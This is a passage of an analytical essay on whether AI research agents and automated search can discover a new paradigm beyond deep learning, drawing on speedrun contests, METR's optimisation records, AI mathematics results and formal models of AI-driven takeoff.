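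The novelty result may partly reflect poor testing. The agents sometimes tried a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, and so dropped it too early. This puts unfamiliar methods at the greatest disadvantage, because the existing settings suit the method being replaced.

A larger test in August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covered 153 runs with 18 models, this time without internet access. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, while the human record had by then fallen to 2,600.

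| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 recovered most of the human contestants' gains over the baseline in less than nine days. It had no access to their latest code, though it could have learned many of the underlying ideas in training. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs, and nearly all the models arrived at the same successful ideas.

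Stronger models did better because they ran experiments more carefully. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one unlucky run or treated their own crashes as evidence against it. Stronger ones repeated tests with borderline results, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas when the recipe changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but improved them together. The rules of Safdar and Saadeldin's experiment prevented its agent from doing this.

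In three months, the best agent went from needing the latest human proposals to coming close to the human record without them, but its work did not become more novel to the same degree. Meanwhile, human contestants had lowered the record to 330 steps below the one Opus 4.7 set in May.

### Seven records of optimisation

In August 2026, METR assembled the histories of seven problems in which people try to make something faster, smaller or stronger. It checked whether the rate of progress changed around January 2026, when AI could plausibly have begun to affect the overall pace, and found no clear acceleration in any of them.

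| Problem | Recent history | Credit to AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Regular progress since September 2025 | Five contributions, with a small share of the gain |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Latest accepted record 23% faster than the one before | The latest accepted record |
| Hutter Prize (compressing a fixed piece of Wikipedia) | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi (software for optimisation problems with whole-number variables) | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 | None |
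| MIPLIB (best known solutions to a library of such problems) | Largest waves of improvement in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Stockfish (chess program) | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One patch that made it 0.6% faster |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | Down by 0.0024 between 2010 and 2024 | None |

The CIFAR-10 speedrun, the image equivalent of the NanoGPT contest, is a race to train a network to 94% accuracy on one A100 chip. Hiverge's system cut the record from 2.59 seconds to about 2 seconds. A later claim of 1.828 seconds with Claude Fable has not been accepted, and there are doubts about whether it kept to the spirit of the rules. Neither gain is especially large compared with earlier gains in the contest.

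By contrast, reported vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Those in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and researchers had confirmed AI's role in at least 18 of those 39.

Counts of software flaws and counts of speed records are not quite comparable, because anyone can find more flaws by searching more code, while a new record has to beat every earlier result. Of the 36 flaws in cURL, 22 were of low severity. METR also suggests that the difference may come from money, since companies have spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities with AI and few people have spent much on Stockfish or MIPLIB.

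The finding of no acceleration is weaker than the count of seven series implies, because most of the evidence for 2026 comes from four of them: the two speedruns, Stockfish and MIPLIB. The Gurobi series ended with the 2025 release, so it had no data from after the point where METR looked for a change. The Hutter Prize record had not improved since 2023, nor the exponent since 2024. This rules out a burst of public progress on either, but is little evidence of how hard anyone had tried.

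One of the seven series has since changed completely. AlphaEvolve helped lower the exponent slightly in August, and in October OpenAI's machine-generated proof lowered it by about 50 times as much as all the improvements from 2010 to 2024 combined. METR's survey could therefore be out of date for other problems too. A steady pace up to August is weak evidence that the pace will stay steady, especially where one new idea can move a record further than decades of tuning.

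### Work that never becomes public

Contest records leave out failures. A model that set a record after a thousand attempts looks the same as one that set it on the first try, and the same is true of people. AI's part in a success may also go unrecorded, because contributors don't have to disclose whether a language model suggested an idea. METR considers it possible that unacknowledged AI help explains some of the NanoGPT progress since late 2025. If so, the comparison between human and AI records understates what AI contributed.

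The largest gap in the public record is work inside AI companies, which have far more computing power than any contestant and good reasons to keep their methods secret. They do announce some results. Google reported that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol ran the training of a small helper model that predicts upcoming words, which made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Companies choose which results to announce, so outsiders can't tell whether these are the best examples or only the ones safe to publish.

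Public models may also be less useful for this work than internal ones. Anthropic has said that it limits how much its public Fable 5 model can help with frontier model development, including the design of pretraining systems. So contests that use public models could understate how much AI can help the companies' own researchers.

Leading companies rarely make statements about their internal progress, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made one on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he said that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from the same statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If capabilities rose quickly without much larger training runs,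 the methods must have improved.

That makes the public record look even less complete, but Kaplan does not say which methods improved. "Algorithmic progress" often means everything except the amount of compute, including better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of data and training recipes by training models with different combinations of each year's public recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12.0-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. On a log scale, about two-thirds of the gain came from data, which the NanoGPT contest holds fixed. Their experiments used at most 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, so the results may not apply to frontier training.

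Reinforcement learning after pretraining is another part of algorithmic progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A contest scored by pretraining loss would have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

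Kaplan also does not say who or what found the better algorithms. The statement is about how companies could pace AI development, so there was no particular reason to assign credit. It is consistent with human researchers coming up with nearly all the ideas, with agents finding many of them, or with people choosing the directions while agents ran the experiments.

The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result was that scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the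 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

Others dispute how much of this is due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing for experiments, and that accounting for this extra computing brings AI's share below 50%. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic may just have made the same change a year later.

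Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. This is some evidence that the company has valuable unpublished methods, but it doesn't indicate whether a machine invented any of them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of the company's AI research is performed by AI. These figures would help, but they would not show how much of the research AI originates. If a person thinks of a new optimizer and agents run all thousand experiments that make it work, AI has done most of the research even though the central idea came from a person.

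## Why searches have stayed close to known methods

Most of what automated search has found is tuned or composed, whether the search used evolution, reinforcement learning or a language model. There are at least six explanations. Several can be true at once, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| People drew the search space | Wider spaces should produce stranger designs |
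| Small tests reject ideas that win only at scale | Searches that compare designs at several sizes should pick different winners |
| New approaches start out rough and suit existing hardware badly | Unfamiliar designs should gain the most from extra tuning and custom code |
| Language models favour what their training data contains | Searches without a language model should be more original, and models should fail where familiar ideas run out |
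| Searches have had little compute and time | Novelty should rise with the budget |
| Breakthroughs are rare for anyone | People's work should look much the same under the same grader |

### The limits people set

The early architecture searches fit the first explanation best, because their lists of operations could not express attention. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) points out that these searches combined constrained spaces with success criteria that a computer could check. The constraints made checking easier, because nearly every candidate built from a short list of compatible parts runs and gets a meaningful score.

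A wide search space has not been enough to move searches away from known methods. AutoML-Zero's space held about 10^96 possible 20-line programs and was far less restrictive than typical architecture search spaces, yet its evolutionary search still mostly found known techniques. Research agents can write any program, but their best designs still combine existing techniques.

Lifting one well-chosen restriction may matter more. DiscoRL stopped specifying what an agent should predict, and its search found predictions that seem to be new. In most experiments with coding agents, the remaining restrictions are in the task, which fixes the data, the time limit and the score. An idea that needs different data or a different measure of success therefore can't win, however freely the agent writes code.

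### Curves that cross

The second explanation is easiest to see with two invented methods. Suppose that method A reaches a loss of 2·C^(−0.10) and method B a loss of 3·C^(−0.13), where C is the compute in arbitrary units. B starts out worse but improves faster:

| Compute C | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 740,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

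A search that tests candidates at C = 1,000 keeps A and discards B, even though at C = 10^8 A would need more than four times as much compute to match B.

A search could avoid this mistake by looking at trends. B's loss is 31% higher than A's at C = 100 and 22% higher at C = 1,000, so the gap is closing, and the extra test adds only a tenth to the compute. Predicting where the curves cross is much harder. If B's exponent were 0.12 instead of 0.13, they would cross near C = 640 million instead of 740,000. Real curves also depend on how researchers tune and measure each method. *ArchSpace* (2026) cites work that traced disagreements between published scaling laws to differences in optimizer tuning, learning-rate warm-up and how researchers counted the output layer's compute.

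*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one can differ from scale to scale. However, many of the known reversals favour the established design. According to the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), alternatives can win at particular sizes, but the plain Transformer scales best. When a new design leads only at small sizes, a small test overrates it. This explanation depends on the opposite mistake, in which a small test rejects a design that would have won at a larger size. That mistake is hard to observe because researchers rarely scale up a design that lost a small test.

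Researchers have also lacked the tools to look for such cases. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) notes that the usual benchmarks for architecture search mostly contain small networks, and that many assume a fixed training budget or offer no suitable way to vary the scale. The reliability of a small test also depends on the architecture. For recommendation models, which choose what to show a user, *Predictable Scaling* (2026) found that the best way to shrink the test differed for each of four architectures. For one, even the best small test preserved the ranking only loosely, with a correlation of about 0.5.

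*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) reports that all 41 changes an agent found also worked in other domains, which included molecules, proteins and ordinary language. But the networks had only about 8.6 million parameters and trained for five minutes, and nobody has tested whether the changes also work in larger models.

Some important ideas do well even in small tests. The Transformer beat the LSTM in the small runs by Gundlach and colleagues, and Muon came from a contest that used a 124-million-parameter model. Current searches would miss any ideas that lose at small scale but win at large scale, and no one knows how many of these there are.

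### Rough drafts and the hardware lottery

A new method has to compete with methods that people have refined for years. It has no well-tested settings and no fast code, so its first score depends on its tuning and implementation as well as on the idea itself. Some agents in the NanoGPT contest made the mistake of judging new optimizers by their first scores and abandoned them before retuning the learning rate.

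In *AIM*, Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) link the problem to what a system searches over. AlphaEvolve and similar systems search over code, which makes it hard to separate a promising direction from the engineering of a particular program. AIM keeps a list of ideas written in words, groups them by theme, and picks which to implement next. An auditor checks that the code implements the idea. If an idea fails, the system can repair it and try again. On ten engineering and model-development tasks, AIM beat the strongest rival by 1.6 points on one group and 4.9 on the other. This suggests that separating ideas from their implementation helps, though the scores don't measure whether the ideas were more original.

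New methods may also not suit the available chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning. Most of the algorithmic parts existed decades before researchers widely accepted it, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications it needs. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for games and films, turned out to be good at them. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

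The same effect could now favor deep learning over competing methods. Suppose a new method needs half as many operations as a Transformer, but each operation takes ten times as long because no chip supports it well. The method then takes five times as long overall, so a search that scores designs by training time rejects it. Hooker gives the real example of capsule networks, an image architecture that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

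*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the Transformer's operations suited GPUs, its success attracted better tools and more investment, and its lead came to look inevitable. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which generates a whole passage and refines it in steps.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are common. But Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, while many automated searches spend only minutes on each candidate. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, which makes the hardware explanation difficult to test.

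Coding agents could reduce the handicap by writing fast code for unusual methods. *KernelShift* (2026) tested this on Arm processors. The stronger agents matched or beat professionally written code for established instruction sets, but struggled with SME2, a newer extension that requires a different way of programming. The SME2 evidence comes from only 20 programs, but it suggests that agents help least with unfamiliar approaches, which would need that help most.

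### The pull of the training data

A language model learns from existing papers and code, so its proposals probably resemble them. In ASI-ARCH's search, only about 7% of the best designs drew mainly on new ideas from the model. In the optimizer contest, nearly all the models arrived at the same successful changes. Ding and colleagues cite critics who blame part of this on preference training, which they say narrows a model's range by adjusting it towards answers people like.

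The use of language models can't be the whole explanation, because AmoebaNet, Primer and AutoML-Zero used none and also ended up with mostly familiar techniques. Agents also stay close to known methods partly because of the instructions they are given. When Chen and colleagues required their agents to use novel methods, the novelty scores rose by more than 20 points.

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) makes a more formal version of the argument. It models systems that generate candidates, check them, store the accepted ones and use those to change what they generate next, and it presents four main results about how such a loop can stall.

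If the updates never make new candidates possible, the system can't discover anything the original model had no chance of generating. A neural network rarely gives a candidate a probability of exactly zero, so in practice what the system can discover depends on how many attempts it can make. A design with a one-in-a-trillion chance per attempt would take about a trillion attempts to find.

The loop can also lock onto its early successes. Suppose that an accepted design i keeps receiving a score at least Δ higher than an undiscovered design k, and that η measures how strongly scores affect the next round. After t rounds,

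P(k) / P(i) ≤ (starting ratio) · e^(−η·Δ·t)

With η·Δ = 0.5, the undiscovered design becomes at least 22,000 times less likely, relative to the accepted one, within 20 rounds. Pulling every update back towards a fixed base model prevents this, but doesn't add possibilities the base model lacked.

Errors in checking cause a third problem, which gets worse as the easy discoveries run out:

false finds per genuine find ≈ (δ · U) / (r · M)

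Here U is the share of candidates that are wrong, δ is the chance that the check accepts a wrong candidate, M is the share that are both right and new, and r is the chance that the check accepts one of those. Take δ = 1%, U = 0.5 and r = 1. If M is 0.1, there is one false find for every 20 genuine ones. If M falls to 0.001, there are five false finds for every genuine one, even though the check is as accurate as before.

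If the j-th most likely discovery turns up with probability proportional to j^(−α), with α greater than 1, then making D different discoveries takes an amount of search proportional to D^α. With α = 1.5, making ten times as many discoveries takes about 32 times as much search.

These theorems describe how a search could fail, but they don't show that language models are more limited than people, who also can't propose ideas they would never think of. The law for search effort holds only if the probabilities follow that pattern. The model also treats discoveries as separate items in a fixed space and, as Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out conceptual reframing, which is a large omission when the discovery is a new paradigm.

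### Effort and base rates

Automated searches have had far less time than human researchers. METR estimates that each 1% of speed-up takes 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the 31-fold gain in the NanoGPT speedrun, a single narrow contest, would have taken about 5,500 hours, or nearly three working years. The true figure may be lower, because the early gains were probably easier. An agent in TasteVal gets at most 120 hours per attempt.

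Larger compute budgets have not yet made searches more original. VeLO's large budget went to training one kind of learned optimizer, and Prime Intellect's agents found no fundamentally new method. When a search keeps refining its current best design, extra compute seems to produce more tuning. Choi and colleagues conclude from theory that covering a broad range of ideas becomes more valuable when many directions look plausible and only a few can compete. If that is true of new paradigms, searches have put too much compute into refining their best designs and too little into trying different ones.

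The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone finds a new paradigm. Under the same grader, the experts in TasteVal produced no inventions either. Suppose the whole field finds one new paradigm every five years and automated searches have made up 2% of its research effort. Over ten years, those searches would find an expected 0.04 new paradigms and have a 96% chance of finding none. Both inputs are guesses, but with any similar figures, the lack of a machine-made paradigm so far is weak evidence about what machines can do.

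This explanation doesn't imply that discoveries will stay rare, because a base rate reflects the researchers and tools of the past. Mathematics offers a recent example. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, about two of 100 open conjectures would be resolved every three years. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 resolutions in six months among the 100 most-discussed open problems, during a wave of AI results. The lists differ, and AI Impacts warns of biases in its data, but neither comes close to explaining a roughly 90-fold difference in rate.

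### Mathematics as a test of originality

Language models have solved famous open problems, which suggests that their training data does not confine them to what people already knew. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 of these problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the problems have full solutions and 42% have a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that the formal proof is 17 million lines of Lean code long.

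The explanation could still hold if the models mostly found counterexamples, which are single objects that disprove a general claim. A search can sometimes find one by trying many objects, with little new theory. This view gained some support in August, when Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that nearly all the models' most famous results were counterexamples, though they could also prove difficult statements. Gowers also warned that the category is hard to define. One can rephrase a theorem about all sufficiently large numbers as the discovery of one number with a special property, but nobody would call its proof a counterexample.

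Later results removed most of that support. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Many of the proofs seem to combine known techniques. One of the October papers proved that the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a strip where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues describe its main step as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite constructions in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common.

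Other proofs moved further from the expected route. One concerns whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians settled the question for whole numbers in 1970, and they had tried to extend that result by using a certain kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions. OpenAI's proof avoids that definition. This resembles Boden's transformational creativity on a small scale, because the model dropped a step that others had treated as necessary.

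A strong form of the training-data explanation therefore looks wrong. Models may well draw nearly all their techniques from the literature, but they can connect distant parts of it in ways that specialists had missed, sometimes with important results. Many of these proofs would count as "composed" on the four-grade scale, as the Transformer arguably does.

### From proofs to learning algorithms

The successes in mathematics came with many failures. OpenAI's model produced results on roughly one in eleven of the about 4,000 problems it attempted. Success rates were lower in *FrontierMath Erdős*, where Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also cite the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that companies announce successes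 but rarely failures, which makes the true success rate hard to know.

A low success rate does little harm when a computer can reject the failures. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each OpenAI result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total per success was about $1,000 to $11,000, which is very little for a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades.

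Machine learning has no way to reject bad ideas with as little compute as a proof checker such as Lean. Lean accepts no invalid proofs of the statement it is given, so δ is zero in the NOVA formula and false discoveries don't accumulate. A training run gives a noisy score, which can depend on the random seed, the settings and faults in the evaluator. A checked proof also stays valid, while a new architecture that works at one size may fail at a larger one, and testing that takes another, larger training run.

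The comparison applies best to the parts of machine learning with exact checks. Ding and colleagues find that language models have had their clearest successes in research when paired with an automatic verifier, citing FunSearch and AlphaEvolve among their examples. An agent can count the multiplications in an algorithm or time a kernel on a chip, but it has no such check for whether a new learning rule would still be better in a model a million times larger.

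Even an exact check may test for something that doesn't matter in practice. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The usual method takes about n·log n steps for n data points, and the new one lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, ignoring any overhead, that saves less than one step in a trillion. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it in practice soon. It is still an advance in mathematics because it shows that n·log n is not the limit, but there would be no reason to keep it in a search for better AI.

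Mathematicians had also done part of the work by stating the conjectures, which specified what the models had to prove and what the checker should accept. Nobody has stated the search for a successor to deep learning that precisely. A researcher would first have to decide what the new system should be better at, how small a test can be, and how long to persist with an underperforming approach. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues showed that agents have so far been weak at judgments of this kind.

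## What the record implies for AI-discovered paradigms

Automated search has improved deep learning in many small ways since 2016 without replacing it. Some people nevertheless think that AI could discover a replacement, and that the discovery would cause an abrupt takeoff. The argument needs four premises:

1. Learning methods far better than today's exist.
2. AI systems can find one of them.
3. They can find it with the computing power that companies already have or will soon have.
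4. The new method then raises AI capabilities within months, not decades.

If each of the four premises has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. The search record mainly concerns the second and third. It can't settle the first, because a search can miss a method that exists. It also has little bearing on the fourth, because no search has yet found a new paradigm whose effects anyone could time.

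### Does a far better method exist?

Steven Byrnes argues for the first premise in the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*. The evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, yet that one design let people invent farming, science and computers, which have little to do with life on the African savannah. Since nobody knows how the cortex works, Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

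The usual objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a long-standing $1 million prize. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved it. The example still shows that a valuable result can take a long time to reach, but it now also shows that AI can help.

Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* raised other objections. One pointed out that several newer architectures, such as RWKV and Mamba, match the Transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck could be a property of the whole approach, so a different one might avoid it. A third suspected that the cortex does roughly what a Transformer does and that language models lack equivalents of other brain areas. If so, the successor might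 be a language model with additions.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* asks how new a paradigm human-level AI would need. It arranges the main discoveries in AI as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through deep learning and the Transformer to chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, and considers where the path to human-level AI would branch off. A language model that kept learning after its release would branch off very recently, while a system without gradient descent would branch off decades earlier. Today's agents are more likely to find a recent branch, since they mostly modify and combine existing methods.

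### From "has not" to "will not"

The simplest argument against the second premise is induction. Automated searches have tested an enormous number of designs in ten years and found no new paradigm, so they probably won't find one.

However, most of those searches could not read the literature, form a hypothesis or interpret a failed experiment. Zoph and Le's controller chose filter sizes and connections from a list, and AutoML-Zero changed lines of code at random. Their failures are almost no evidence about a system that has those abilities.

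Capable agents have a very short record. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until faster growth began in December 2025, and only the newest models have passed the expert baseline.

It is generous to assume that agents matched the entire human field for the past year. Even so, if the guess of one new paradigm every five years is right, there would be about an 82% chance that they found none in that year. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that agents are this good and that they will never find a paradigm should now put the first possibility at about 45%. This is a small change from 50%, and a discovery from 2026 might not have been recognised yet.

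The reply can be used to excuse any failure, because whenever one generation of agents finds nothing new, people can say that the next will be more capable. To be more than an excuse, it has to include the prediction that novelty will rise with capability. The evidence for that in machine learning is thin so far, since the stronger models in the optimizer contest and in TasteVal got better results without any fundamentally new method. The recent mathematical proofs are better evidence, though they come from a field where a computer can check the answer.

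Byrnes accepts the first premise and rejects the second. He expects language models to help the people who discover the new paradigm, much as Google and the programming library PyTorch help them now, but doesn't expect the models to discover it themselves. On this view, the lack of machine-made paradigms is not reassuring, because people could still discover a new paradigm.

A commenter on the essay objected that the success of language models is the main reason to expect powerful AI soon. If language models can't reach human-level research, the commenter saw no strong reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. If they can, they would probably be very powerful before they found such a paradigm, and the discovery would come during a takeoff already under way.

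### The compute that a discovery would need

Past searches relied on small trials, so they may have rejected methods that outperform others only at large scale. How much this matters depends on how many undiscovered methods are of this kind.

Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need very little compute. He guesses that one consumer gaming GPU could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into training language models in 2022. A method that efficient should stand out even in a small test, so the fact that past searches found nothing like it is weak evidence that no such method exists. The evidence is weak because most search spaces could not express such a method, and a test of labelling photographs or predicting text for five minutes might not reveal its strengths.

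If the better method's advantage appears only at large scale, past searches provide even less evidence about whether it exists, but finding it becomes much more expensive. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. A training run of that size cost about $200,000 at the time, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

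One such run uses about 5,000 times the whole compute budget of a TasteVal attempt. A company can easily pay for a hundred of them. But Prime Intellect's agents trained about 10,000 small models for a single contest, and 10,000 of the larger runs would cost $2 billion at the first price. The third premise is therefore plausible if an agent can choose a few dozen promising ideas for large tests, but doubtful if it has to try thousands. Better judgment about which experiments to run would substitute for compute, which is why forecasters focus on it so much.

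### How quickly the gain would arrive

Earlier paradigm changes in machine learning were gradual. Suitable hardware for backpropagation took decades to arrive, and the Transformer's advantage grew over several years as companies built larger computers. Byrnes thinks the next change will be abrupt. He estimates that going from a new paradigm's first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, while the AI 2027 scenario assumes millions of person-years.

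A new paradigm may be adopted faster than past ones were, mainly because the hardware now exists. A method that needed less compute than a language model could run at full scale in existing data centres once someone wrote efficient code for it. Muon, a much smaller advance, went from the speed contest to the training of Kimi K2 in less than a year. But Muon fitted into an existing kind of network, whereas a new kind of learner might need new data, software and chips. No past case shows how long those would take to produce with AI doing the work.

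### Apples within reach

Agents find many improvements quickly and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this pattern by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple eventually. An agent picks faster but can reach only the lowest part of the tree. The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

remaining = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

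Here λ is the share of improvements within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and agent work, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. The first term covers improvements that both people and agents can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

Take λ = 0.6, r_A = 5 and r_H = 1. At the start, a little money spent on agents finds three times as many improvements as the same money spent on people, because agents work five times as fast on 60% of the tree. Their advantage disappears as the low apples run out. The two returns become equal when spending on agents reaches

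x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)] = (1/5) · ln 6 ≈ 0.36

At that point 50% of the improvements remain, including 10% that the agents can reach and 40% that they can't. All further money should go to people, because agents alone could never reduce the remaining share below 40%, however much anyone spent on them.

| Total spending | Left by agents alone | Left by people alone | Left by agents up to 0.36, then people |
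|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 41% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 14% | 10% |

People working alone catch up with agents at a budget of about 0.9. The best plan uses both, but the agents' contribution is a one-time gain. Once people take over again, each unit of spending removes the same fraction of what remains as it did before.

Agents can also get further on a problem that people have already worked on, because people have made some of the harder improvements. This fits the second round of Karpathy's experiment, when the agent had human inventions to copy. The difference between easy and hard improvements also explains why two agents are not worth twice as much as one. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated in early 2026 that agents could improve a well-studied program as much as a professional could in a week to a month, but that running the agent again would not double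 the gain.

A new paradigm would be near the top of this tree. The same agents can't reach it with extra spending, but a more capable generation might. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each generation to bring a jump followed by diminishing returns, although frequent releases would make overall progress look smooth.

In a second version of the model, agents work on AI itself, so the improvements they find make the next generation taller. Progress sustains itself without human help if

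f(λ) · β > 1

where f(λ) is the density of improvements just above the agents' current reach and β is how much each harvested share raises that reach. Suppose agents' reach rises by 0.01, the density there is 1.5 and β is 0.8. The agents gain 0.015 of all improvements, which raises the next generation's reach by 0.012, and the steps keep growing. With a density of 1, the next step is 0.008, then 0.0064, and the whole series adds only 0.05. (Improvements that people have already found don't count again, so the density should include only those still on the tree.)

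On this account, many ordinary improvements could eventually bring a new paradigm within reach, but the process could stop first if easy improvements become too scarce. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pretraining offers relatively few of them, because it takes a long and expensive run to learn whether a change works at scale. Ways of prompting and organising existing models probably offer more.

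The model is better for interpreting results than for predicting them. It defines a low apple as one that agents can pick, so nobody can measure λ in advance. It also leaves out the compute that experiments need and assumes a single tree with a fixed number of apples. The Transformer opened up a large supply of new improvements, many of them easy, and another real paradigm change might do the same.

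### Models in which small gains are enough

The apple-picking model tracks which improvements remain, but most models of takeoff measure software progress with a single number. A hundred small gains can raise that number as much as one discovery, so takeoff in these models does not require a new paradigm.

Davidson and Eth (2025) examined this possibility under the name "software intelligence explosion". Once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then find further improvements. A standard growth formula shows when the cycle speeds up:

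growth rate of S = k · R^a / S^b

S is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, and b measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI running on a fixed number of chips does all the research, R grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate of S becomes k · S^(a − b). Progress accelerates if a is greater than b and slows if b is greater than a.

For example, suppose that a − b = 0.3 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling takes about 81% as long as the one before, so ten doublings take 28 months instead of the 60 they would take at a constant pace. None of the doublings has to involve a new idea, because seventy 1% improvements are enough for one doubling if they compound.

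Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both better software and more hardware, but in the explosion all of the progress would have to come from software.

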